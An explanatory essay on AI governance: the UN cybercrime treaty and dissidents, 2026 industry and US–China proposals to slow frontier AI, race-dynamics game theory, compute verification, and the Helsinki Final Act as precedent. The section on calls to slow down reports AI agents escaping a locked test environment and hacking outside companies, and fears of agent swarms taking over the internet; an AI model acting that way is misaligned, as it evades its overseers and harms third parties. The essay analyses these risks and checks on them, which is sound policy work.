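If C has independent courts, the request will probably fail. But the treaty allows C to refuse without expressly requiring it to, so if C's government is friendly with A, it can send the data. A can also ask C to keep the request confidential, so Leyla may not learn of it until someone comes to her door.

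Two general safeguards might help Leyla. Members must apply the treaty in line with their human rights obligations, and nothing in it permits them to suppress expression, peaceful assembly or other freedoms. Police powers must also be proportionate and, where appropriate, subject to independent review and a remedy. But each country provides these protections through its own law, and the treaty creates no court or committee to hear her complaint.

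Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other rights groups urged governments to reject the treaty or not sign it. They object that it covers far more than cybercrime, that governments can define ordinary criticism as a serious crime, and that the safeguards are weakest in the countries where people most need them. Security researchers also fear prosecution because the treaty does not clearly protect people who break into a system to find and report its flaws.

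Supporters reply that criminals work across borders and police need a lawful way to pursue them. Poorer countries outside the Budapest Convention struggle to get evidence from abroad, even when their own citizens are the victims of fraud or child abuse. Supporters add that the UN treaty has more explicit human rights clauses than earlier UN crime treaties. They can point out that the Budapest Convention covers electronic evidence of any crime, with no four-year threshold. They can also argue that governments willing to help each other pursue dissidents can do so without a treaty.

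These are good replies, especially the last, but they leave out the difference in membership. A country outside the Council of Europe can join the Budapest Convention only if existing members agree to invite it, while any state can join the UN treaty. The invitation rule lets members consider a country's courts before they accept a duty to help its police, though it doesn't keep out every abusive government.

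The UN treaty opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025 and stays open until 31 December 2026. By early 2026 it had more than 70 signatories, including China, Russia, Britain and the EU, but hardly any of the 40 ratifications it needs to take effect. The United States did not sign in Hanoi, which matters because American companies hold so much of the world's email and social media data.

### Wider membership and weaker protection for dissent

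Texts that need approval from more governments tend to offer less protection to people who oppose those governments. According to Chatham House, UN negotiators who need consensus tend to settle on the weakest terms that everyone will accept. When this happens, the government that most dislikes a clause on protest has the most influence over it.

The General Assembly's 2024 resolution on AI seems to contradict this, since every member let its strong language on rights pass. They could do so because the resolution imposed no duties, and a government that monitors its critics loses little by accepting language that nobody can enforce. Wide membership therefore seems to require wording on dissent that is either weak or unenforceable.

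Deciding by majority vote can produce a better treaty than requiring consensus. During the final negotiations on the cybercrime treaty, Iran asked to delete a clause saying that the treaty must not be interpreted as permitting the suppression of freedoms. Governments voted 102 to 23 to keep the clause, with 26 abstentions. If it had needed unanimous agreement, Iran alone could have removed it. Most of the world's governments were willing to defend free expression on paper, so it is also misleading to treat developing countries as a bloc opposed to civil liberties.

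The harm a wide membership can do also depends on what members must do for each other. A repressive government can make a speech in the Global Dialogue, but under the cybercrime treaty it can request data about its critics and answer similar requests from friendly governments. If 15 such governments join, each could send requests to the 14 others, making 210 possible routes for requests; with 30 governments, there would be 870. The risk therefore grows faster than the membership, although the treaty would add less danger than these totals imply because many of these governments already cooperate.

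Leaving out repressive governments also has a drawback, because a group made up only of democracies can't reassure anyone about China or hear what Chinese officials fear. The panel and the dialogue might help a little with both. In the stag hunt described earlier, shared evidence about AI's dangers could make each side more confident that the other will show restraint, though the ban on military subjects limits this effect.

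## Proposals for mutual restraint by the United States, China and AI companies

A UN agreement needs support from most of the world's governments, but a slowdown in frontier AI development would need only the United States, China and the companies that build the most capable models. In 2026, AI company employees and executives and the American and Chinese presidents all discussed some form of restraint. Their proposals focus on losing control of AI and on its use in cyberattacks or war, and hardly address repression.

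### The calls to slow down

Two disclosures by AI companies helped start the debate, according to Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 4 June, Anthropic said that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of its code and that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. It became the first frontier company to call for a globally coordinated way to pause. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies.

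A week later, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They asked Washington to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026), but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI backed the aim in a statement, which the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

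Anthropic's chief executive went further in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September. He feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this alone.
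- Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei noted that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult. Competition law generally bars rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so companies might need government permission to slow down together.

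Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) followed in November with an outline for American legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, undergo testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast they could use AI to build better AI, requiring them to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep export controls on chips.

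On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). OpenAI suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A company could comply with such a limit while making its models much better at hacking.

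### The opponents

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, says companies worried about their own models are free to slow down but should ask for nothing in return. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he wants product liability rather than government approval to keep them careful. Sacks told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

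As Sacks rightly says, a worried company can slow down by itself. But if its competitors carry on, it loses customers and the danger remains. Liability works well when a chatbot gives one person harmful medical advice, because a court can make the company pay. It works badly for the disasters Amodei describes, because a company can't pay damages larger than everything it owns and may therefore accept a small chance of causing such a disaster.

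Other critics distrust Anthropic itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes harm more likely, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Rules that slow everyone could preserve its lead. This is a good reason for Congress to write the rules itself instead of letting Anthropic draft them, but it has little bearing on whether a slowdown would reduce the danger. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside his company by December.

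### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies made voluntary promises about internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Reuters reported that the companies agreed in December to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

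None of these terms slows anyone down, and Trump used the occasion to support a rapid expansion of data centres. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the message as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The audits could still help prepare for a later agreement on speed, which would need people who already know how to inspect a frontier company. However, auditors have a reason to be lenient when the company chooses and pays them.

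### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held the first round of a new series of AI talks in September, as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Biden and Xi had already made their promise about nuclear weapons in 2024. During Xi's state visit to Washington later in September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese account, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the nearly identical American text. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

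Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the next meeting to cover risk warnings and an exchange of standards for testing large models, the Chinese news site Phoenix reported in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they also agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

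That promise covers more than the 2024 one, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but it is vaguer, since an officer who approves a list of targets after a few seconds counts as "involved". Neither government has announced any inspections or limits on training. Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

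### How a race turns into risk

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early and influential model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. The model works as follows:

1. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so the team's score is *c* − *s*.
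3. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.
4. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*. The letter *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level *s* slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ, which measures how much skill matters relative to corner-cutting. If the enmity between teams is *e*, winning instead of an equally careful rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous, but that matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*ne*), and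 teams choose full safety if that number is above 1. More teams or more enmity lowers safety, and a higher μ raises it because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins.

Armstrong and his colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their solutions give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
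| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The surprising result is that the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. The leader can then be only as careful as its lead allows. A team that is 0.3 ahead of a complete enemy can maintain a safety level of at most 0.3. At any higher level, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety enough to overtake. Teams that don't know how close the race is can't adjust to it in this way.

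This matters for the 2026 proposals because several would have companies share more information. A company can report that it has completed its safety tests without revealing how far ahead it is, but publishing its latest capability scores might reveal its lead to rivals. An agreement could reasonably require companies to report completed safety tests but not capability scores. OpenAI's proposed limits would pose a problem here because companies would have to show how close they were to each one.

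The numbers are not forecasts. The model assumes a single race with one winner, in which the teams can't make an agreement or learn from a near miss. It also assumes that disaster is no worse than a hated rival's victory. This assumption matters a great deal, and the newer models change it.

### When restraint serves a state's own interest

A common objection to a moratorium is that each state would do better by racing, whatever its rival did. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that this depends on how bad a government expects losing control to be. They study two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A pause brings the risk down to zero, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure the researchers base loosely on surveys of AI experts. The choice depends on four other quantities:

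- the gap in capability between the states
- the winner's advantage, from 0 (both benefit equally) to 1 (the loser gets nothing)
- uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, and how
- *C*, the cost of catastrophe, where 1 equals the benefit of winning safely.

A simplified version shows how the argument works. Take two equally capable states and let the winner take everything. Suppose that a state that races beats one that pauses nine times in ten, and that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. A's average payoffs are:

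| | *C* = 1 | *C* = 5 | *C* = 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A races, B pauses | 0.63 | 0.09 | −3.29 |
| A pauses, B races | −0.04 | −0.58 | −3.95 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −4.08 |

At *C* = 1, A does better by racing whatever B does, which is the prisoner's dilemma. At *C* = 5, A should pause if B pauses and race if B races, as in a stag hunt. At *C* = 30, A should pause even if B races, because a second racer only makes the catastrophe more likely. With these assumptions, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when *C* passes about 2, and pausing becomes A's better choice whatever B does at about 22. Between those values, A's choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to pause. A government that puts *C* at 5 should pause if it thinks there is more than a 38 percent chance that its rival will, but at *C* = 3 that chance must be more than 67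 percent.

Roussel and colleagues' full model has a fourth outcome, in which the leader pauses and the follower races to catch up. Racing is most tempting in the model when the two sides are nearly level, which is discouraging for the United States and China, whose best AI models are at most months apart. But a smaller prize for winning makes a pause easier. If the loser in the simplified version still gets 0.3, mutual restraint becomes stable once *C* passes about 1.1.

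The conclusion depends heavily on the 15 percent risk. If racing carried a 5 percent risk, *C* would have to be nearly 8, rather than 2, before either state had any reason to pause. Nobody knows the true figure. Sacks would presumably choose a very low one, and a government that agreed with him would be rational to race. A government's decision also depends on what it believes, and Roussel and colleagues cite polls and open letters as evidence that fear of AI is growing. In one poll, 64 percent of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe, but that doesn't show what Xi or Trump believes. Roussel and colleagues accept that the room for a moratorium looks limited for now. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

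Martin and Kelly (2026) claim in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In the simplified version of their model, this is always true only when costs are highest. When costs are in the middle range, restraint is rational for a state that trusts its rival. At lower costs, it is rational only if someone can punish cheating.

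Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give three reasons why a race might be worse for a state than its leaders expect. First, at most one side can win, and it may not be the United States. Second, a race could start a war, because leaders might hand nuclear decisions to machines to save time, or strike early for fear that a rival's AI would soon make their own missiles useless. Third, people could lose control of AI altogether, which would also harm the state that won the race.

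Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If so, the United States may be speeding up in response to a race that China hasn't joined, and talks could easily correct the mistake. But the evidence is mixed. In September 2025, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to build superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. The plan is a company's and not government policy, but American officials could hardly ignore it.

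### Reasons to expect cheating

Repeated dealings normally help rivals cooperate, because a government that cheats now loses the benefits of cooperation later. That deterrent disappears if one successful violation can decide the contest. A state that secretly trained an AI capable of rapidly improving itself might gain such a lead that its rival's threat to resume racing no longer mattered. The more powerful rival governments expect AI to become, the more they need an agreement, but the more each could gain by breaking it.

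Arms agreements can fail when nobody checks compliance. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which provided for no routine inspections, and then secretly expanded its germ weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Soviet leaders apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too. AI would be easier to hide in some ways because it is software. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive, so a thief can acquire one without training it.

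Neither government can easily promise what it will do in five years. American chip policy has changed direction several times since 2022, and the next president may drop whatever Trump signs. China's government is more stable but lets outsiders see much less. The present truce is also weak. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think new American curbs on chips, an unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington will test it.

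Much of the debate over these proposals comes from disagreement about which failure is worse. People who most fear a Chinese victory will want to race unless inspectors can detect nearly all cheating. An imperfect agreement is acceptable to those who most fear losing control of AI, because delaying a rival's secret project by even a year leaves more time for safety research.

### How inspectors could check an agreement

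Governments have traditionally checked arms agreements by counting weapons. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise. Inspectors could instead monitor the inputs to large-scale training, especially advanced chips and electricity.

| Check | What it could detect | What it could miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Register of advanced chips | Chips that disappear or change hands | Smuggled chips and secret factories |
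| Satellite images and power records | Large new data centres | Training spread over many small sites |
| Logs kept by the chips | Undeclared training at a registered site | Training on unregistered chips |
| Evaluators inside companies | Skipped tests and undisclosed models | Work in a building they never enter |

The most developed plan for monitoring chips is in Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was training. Inspectors would pick chips at random, and the company would keep enough information about its training runs to show them how the records on those chips were produced. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards to prevent anyone from building up a hidden stock.

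Random checks can work well at a known site. If a data centre has 100,000 chips and uses 5,000 of them for a secret run, an inspector who examines 60 random chips has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 5,000 (1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>). But the chance is zero if the secret run uses chips in a building the inspector doesn't know about. The chip register would have gaps from the first day, because smugglers have already brought restricted Nvidia chips into China.

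Large training runs are hard to hide for now. Training a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations in three months would take about 32,000 H200 chips running at 40 percent of their maximum speed. With cooling, the chips would need around 45 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of homes, and a foreign intelligence service would have a good chance of noticing. If better algorithms reduced the computing needed by a factor of ten, 3,200 chips and less than 5 megawatts would be enough, and an ordinary industrial building could house them. Checks based on computing power therefore become less effective as algorithms improve, and any limit on computing would have to be lowered over time.

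Embedded evaluators could notice things that chip logs don't record, such as a safety test that managers decided to skip. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and Anthropic has begun working with some. It is much harder to imagine Beijing letting Americans work inside Alibaba, or Washington admitting Chinese officials to OpenAI, where they might learn how to copy its models. But the Cold War shows that it isn't impossible. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors beside an American one for 13 years, although they mostly checked what left the factories and didn't read the designs.

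Evaluators can already examine a single company's systems if it agrees to give them access. Satellite images and power records can reveal large data centers, but not what the chips inside are doing. Chip logs that could resist tampering by a government that owns the chips and can take them apart are still only a proposal. Politics is also an obstacle. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and remote shutdown features in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that the features existed, but Beijing would probably be just as suspicious of monitoring features designed for a treaty.

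A usable agreement is more likely to begin with modest commitments that each side can check for itself, such as declaring the largest data centres and reporting serious incidents. In a stag hunt, where each government prefers mutual restraint but would race if it expected the other to, these checks could raise a government's confidence enough to make restraint the better choice, even though they couldn't rule out cheating.

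### Whether checking AI means watching people

Most of this monitoring concerns buildings and machines. An inspector checking whether a data centre is training a large model needs its electricity use and chip records, and has no reason to see anyone's messages. Shavit's design excludes ordinary consumer devices. Such a system would be far easier to defend under the human rights test of necessity and proportionality than most national surveillance programmes.

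There are several ways in which it could grow to include people:

- Cloud customers. Someone could rent a forbidden amount of computing in small pieces from many providers, so governments would want providers to check and share their customers' identities. A human rights group that rents servers under a false name might then be exposed.
- Employees. Inspectors might ask to interview researchers or read their internal messages. Researchers in China could face punishment for an honest answer, and in either country a security agency could use the search for cheating to look for critics.
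- Users. A treaty that limited what people do with a model, and not just how companies train it, would require someone to examine the requests that people type.
- Smaller computers. As algorithms improve, the threshold for monitoring would have to fall, and more universities and small companies would come under it.

Governments can limit these dangers in the agreement itself. They could restrict customer checks to very large orders, forbid inspectors from passing personal data to the police, and require a new decision to lower the threshold. Each restriction also makes cheating slightly easier. For example, a ban on reading messages between researchers would make it harder for inspectors to discover that the researchers had split one large training run into several small ones.

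Verification would be harder if an agreement also covered repression. To check that police were not using a language model to look for dissidents, a foreign inspector would have to know what the police had asked it, and the records would contain private information about the people the agreement was meant to protect. A domestic court could examine such records in confidence and would be better suited to the task than an inspector from a rival power, whom few governments would admit.

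### What restraint would do for individual rights

In these models a government can win, lose or suffer a catastrophe, but no term represents the rights of its people. If two countries paused together, imprisoning their critics would not change the payoff either receives for mutual restraint.

Restraint that averted a catastrophe would still protect everyone's life, without which no other right is worth much. Restraint could also protect rights indirectly by making war less likely, since governments suspend freedoms in wartime and sometimes use the war as a pretext. Rendall and colleagues' argument about war may therefore matter more for privacy and free expression than their argument about superintelligence, although they don't make this connection. They also point out that a state with superintelligence might dominate all the others. If that state turned to repression, its victims would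 have no foreign court or government to protect them and nowhere to flee.

A verified slowdown would also make haste harder to justify. Secretary Hegseth cited the need for speed to justify his "Barrier Removal Board", an argument that would be much weaker if China had accepted the same limits. A wait of 60 to 90 days between models would give evaluators time to check whether a new model makes mass surveillance cheaper, but they would do so only if the law required it. Amodei's September essay lists the risks as loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption, and does not include state surveillance.

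A pause in frontier AI development would change very little where governments want control for its own sake, even if both countries fully complied. Chinese police can already read messages and recognise faces with the models they have. The US government's demand for "any lawful use" of Claude had little to do with Chinese progress. Tenant-screening software in Colorado could also stay in use, because it is nowhere near the frontier.

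An agreement could make repression look more respectable. Bessent wants the two countries to exchange standards for testing models. China's current standard combines checks for genuine dangers with political censorship. If American officials recognised the whole standard as equivalent to their own "safety testing", Beijing could present its censorship as an accepted part of AI safety. Negotiators could avoid this by listing the risks the agreement covers, such as help with biological weapons or attempts to escape human control, and explicitly excluding political content.

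Governments that need a rival's cooperation may also criticise it less. In 2002, when the United States wanted China's support against terrorism, it listed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, an obscure Uyghur group, as a terrorist organisation. China cited the group's threat for years to justify its treatment of Uyghurs in general, and the United States removed the group from one of its terrorist lists only in 2020. In a future AI negotiation, China might ask the United States to lift export restrictions on Hikvision and the Xinjiang police in return for allowing inspections. An American president who believed that the agreement would prevent a catastrophe could accept those terms.

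None of this is a good reason to refuse a safety agreement, because a more dangerous race would not help Uyghurs or American protesters. Adding strong rights clauses might drive China away, leaving everyone with neither a safety agreement nor rights protections. But slower AI development will not improve rights by itself, so someone would have to bargain for them, as Western governments did with the Soviet bloc in the 1970s.

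## The Helsinki Final Act: human rights in a bargain between Cold War rivals

On 1 August 1975, the leaders of 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act, an agreement on borders, military contacts, trade and human rights. The United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and almost every country in Europe took part, though communist Albania refused. The two superpowers were in a nuclear arms race, and the treaties they negotiated with each other to limit their missiles contained no promises about rights. Both made such promises at Helsinki, and the Soviet government later imprisoned people for monitoring whether it kept them.

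### What each side wanted

The Soviet Union first proposed a European security conference in 1954, hoping to win recognition of the post-war borders, according to American Diplomacy's *Helsinki and Human Rights* (2014). By the 1970s, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev expected such a conference to make those borders and the division of Germany permanent, and to legitimise Soviet rule over Eastern Europe, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *The Helsinki Final Act*.

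The demands on rights came mainly from the nine members of the European Community, with help from neutral countries such as Austria and Switzerland. They wanted people and information to move more freely between East and West. The UK government's *Preparing for Helsinki* (2020) credits Western tactics in the preparatory talks with getting human rights into the text at all. The US Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger, had little patience for the negotiations and called them "multilateral diplomacy run amok". According to the U.S. Helsinki Commission's *The Helsinki Process* (2019), the chapter on humanitarian questions became known as Basket III because delegates dropped their proposals into a separate basket for each field.

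After nearly three years of talks, the CSCE's *Final Act* (1975) gave each side something to quote. (The CSCE was the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, which negotiated it.)

| Subject | What Moscow could quote | What its critics could quote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Borders | Frontiers are "inviolable" | States may change them peacefully and by agreement |
| Internal affairs | No state may intervene in another's | All states will respect human rights, and individuals may "know and act upon" theirs |
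| National laws | Each state decides its own | Those laws must conform with its obligations under international law |

Many of the promises in Basket III were practical. Governments would "favourably consider" requests to visit relatives abroad and would reconsider rejected applications from divided families. They would not expel journalists for doing legitimate work. The soft wording left officials free to refuse, but a family refused three times had something definite to complain about.

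Historians often summarise the Helsinki Final Act as recognition of borders in exchange for commitments on rights. Michael Morgan, quoted in USC Scalar's *The Final Act*, thinks this is misleading because the Act set rules for changing the status quo instead of cementing it. He is right about the text, and West Germany had already accepted the existing borders in treaties with Moscow and Warsaw in 1970, so the West conceded little that was new. But Brezhnev wanted the recognition badly enough to accept clauses on rights in return.

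He probably thought the clauses would do him little harm. Von Saal (2014) concludes in *KSZE-Prozess und Perestroika in der Sowjetunion* that the Kremlin underestimated them. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalls in his memoirs that Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko reassured worried colleagues by saying, "We are masters in our own house." Some of the confidence was sincere. According to Richardson-Little, Dietz and Mark, in *New Perspectives on Socialism and Human Rights in East Central Europe*, Eastern European governments had argued since the 1960s that socialism was the superior form of human rights, so promises to respect them did not seem threatening.

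### Promises without legal force

The Final Act is not a treaty. Its last page describes it as "not eligible for registration" under Article 102 of the UN Charter, which requires states to register their treaties. Western governments did not want to give legal force to the division of Germany or the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states. As a result, the promises on rights had no legal force either.

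The Final Act was not legally binding, but another binding promise with no way to enforce it would have added little for Soviet citizens. Their government had already ratified the binding Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1973, without accepting the procedure that lets individuals complain to the UN Human Rights Committee. Two modest procedural duties in the Final Act turned out to matter more. Each government had to publish the text and make it known "as widely as possible", and all of them had to meet again in Belgrade in 1977 to discuss how they had carried it out.

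### Citizens who checked

The Soviet newspapers Pravda and Izvestia printed the whole text of the Act. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov gathered a few activists in the Moscow flat of another physicist, Andrei Sakharov, and founded the Moscow Helsinki Group, according to the National Security Archive's *Moscow Helsinki Group 40th Anniversary* (2016). Its members worked openly under their own names. They took complaints from prisoners' families, religious believers and deported minorities, and sent typed reports to the governments that had signed the Act. By 1982 they had written nearly 200 reports.

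The group understood that its influence depended on the next conference, in Belgrade. That November, Andropov, head of the Soviet security service (the KGB), described the group's plans to the Politburo in a memo, *Goals of Helsinki Groups* (1976). He reported that Orlov had asked an American diplomat for official recognition and wanted Western leaders to use the group's information at Belgrade. Notes to the memo's English edition add that similar groups had already formed in Ukraine and Lithuania. Groups in Georgia and Armenia followed in 1977.

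In January 1977, a group in Prague that included the playwright Václav Havel published Charter 77. It listed the rights Czechoslovakia had promised in the Final Act and the UN covenants, and described how the government broke each promise. Its supporters ranged from Catholics to reform communists and agreed on little else.

The Polish case fits the pattern less well, because the Workers' Defence Committee (KOR) would probably have existed without Helsinki. It formed in Warsaw in September 1976 to help strikers whom the police had beaten and the courts had jailed. Richardson-Little and colleagues trace it to contacts between left-wing Catholics and disillusioned communists that began after 1968, and note that KOR avoided the language of human rights when it approached workers.

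Monitors also needed somebody abroad to use their reports. The US Congress created a Helsinki commission in 1976, and in 1978 private citizens in New York founded Helsinki Watch, which later became Human Rights Watch.

### The arrests

The KGB had never intended to leave the monitors alone. In December 1975 Andropov told the Politburo that the country had 860 political prisoners, and that between 1971 and 1974 the KGB had given 63,108 people, about 43 a day, "prophylactic treatment", usually a warning. He concluded that the authorities would have to keep jailing dissidents despite foreign attention.

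In his November 1976 memo, he promised measures to "compromise" the group's members and end their work. In January 1977, Andropov and chief Soviet prosecutor Rudenko (1977) reported that searches had turned up weapons, foreign currency and pornography. Activists said officers had planted such items. Police arrested Orlov in February, and in 1978 a court sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp and five in exile for anti-Soviet agitation. By September 1982, only three members were still free and in the country, and they closed the group.

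In Czechoslovakia, the philosopher Jan Patočka, one of Charter 77's first spokesmen, died in March 1977 after long police interrogations. In 1979, a court sentenced Václav Havel to four and a half years in prison.

In a 1985 assessment, the CIA judged that the Soviet authorities had "effectively repressed" open human rights activity. Anyone who measured the Final Act by the number of free dissidents in Moscow on its tenth anniversary that year would have called it a failure.

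### The review conferences

The Belgrade conference ended in March 1978 with a document that did not mention human rights. But American delegates had named individual prisoners in front of Soviet diplomats, which diplomats had mostly avoided doing before.

The next meeting, in Madrid, lasted from 1980 to 1983. Moscow now wanted a European conference on disarmament. Western governments agreed to one, in Stockholm, as part of a package that included special meetings on human rights and on contacts between people. The monitors were in prison by then, but Western delegates could still raise cases from their reports.

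At the Vienna meeting of 1986 to 1989, Moscow again sought Western agreement, this time to host a conference on human rights. Washington and London withheld consent while pressing for the release of political prisoners, easier emigration and an end to the jamming of foreign radio stations. The Soviet government took steps on all three before the meeting closed. The final document also let any signatory demand both information about an individual case and a meeting to discuss it. Mikhail Gorbachev, who had led the country since 1985, had his own reasons for these reforms, so it is hard to say how many of them resulted from the bargaining.

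### Whether the promises brought change

*The Helsinki Effect* (Thomas, 2001) argues that the Final Act contributed directly to the end of communism. In its account, the text gave scattered opponents a common platform, and their complaints changed what Western governments discussed with the East. Sarah Snyder's book, described in the Wilson Center's *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War*, follows the activists who carried information across borders and persuaded governments to act on it. KGB memos support part of this account, since the Politburo would have had little need for reports on only a dozen activists if nobody abroad had been listening to them.

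Richardson-Little and colleagues object that this makes Eastern Europeans look like recipients of a Western idea. Soviet dissidents were already invoking human rights in the late 1960s, and many activists appealed to promises their own socialist governments had made. This undermines the claim that Helsinki created the opposition, but the Act could still have given existing dissidents a better argument and a foreign audience.

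A more serious objection is that neither dissidents nor ideas decided the outcome. In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) cite the Soviet economy's relative decline and the spread of production across borders, which left an isolated country further behind. They also study hardline Soviet officials, who disliked the new ideas but faced the same economic pressure. If even these officials saw a need to retreat, economic pressure must explain much of the change. English replies in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* that this account leaves out the reformers around Gorbachev. Economic trouble gave Soviet leaders a reason to change course, but it did not force them to hold free elections or to keep more than 500,000 troops in their barracks in 1989.

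Kotkin and Gross attribute the collapse of Eastern Europe's communist governments to debt. These governments borrowed from the West to buy consumer goods, could not repay, and borrowed more. An essay in The New York Review of Books faults Kotkin for relying on a single explanation, and Romania shows the problem, because its government had repaid nearly all its foreign debt by the time it fell. Others credit President Reagan's military build-up, which they say was a burden to compete with for a Soviet Union whose armed forces already took perhaps 15 to 20 percent of national output, compared with about 6 percent in the United States. But Soviet leaders answered the build-up with confrontation until Gorbachev took over, so military pressure alone doesn't explain his choices either.

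Albania's government was the only one in Europe that refused to take part in the conference, but communist rule there still collapsed within about two years of 1989. A communist government could therefore fall without having signed the Final Act, although Albanians had by then watched all their neighbours change. Gottfried Niedhart, in a review reposted by the blog Diplomatizzando, finds insufficient proof that the Act undermined the regimes.

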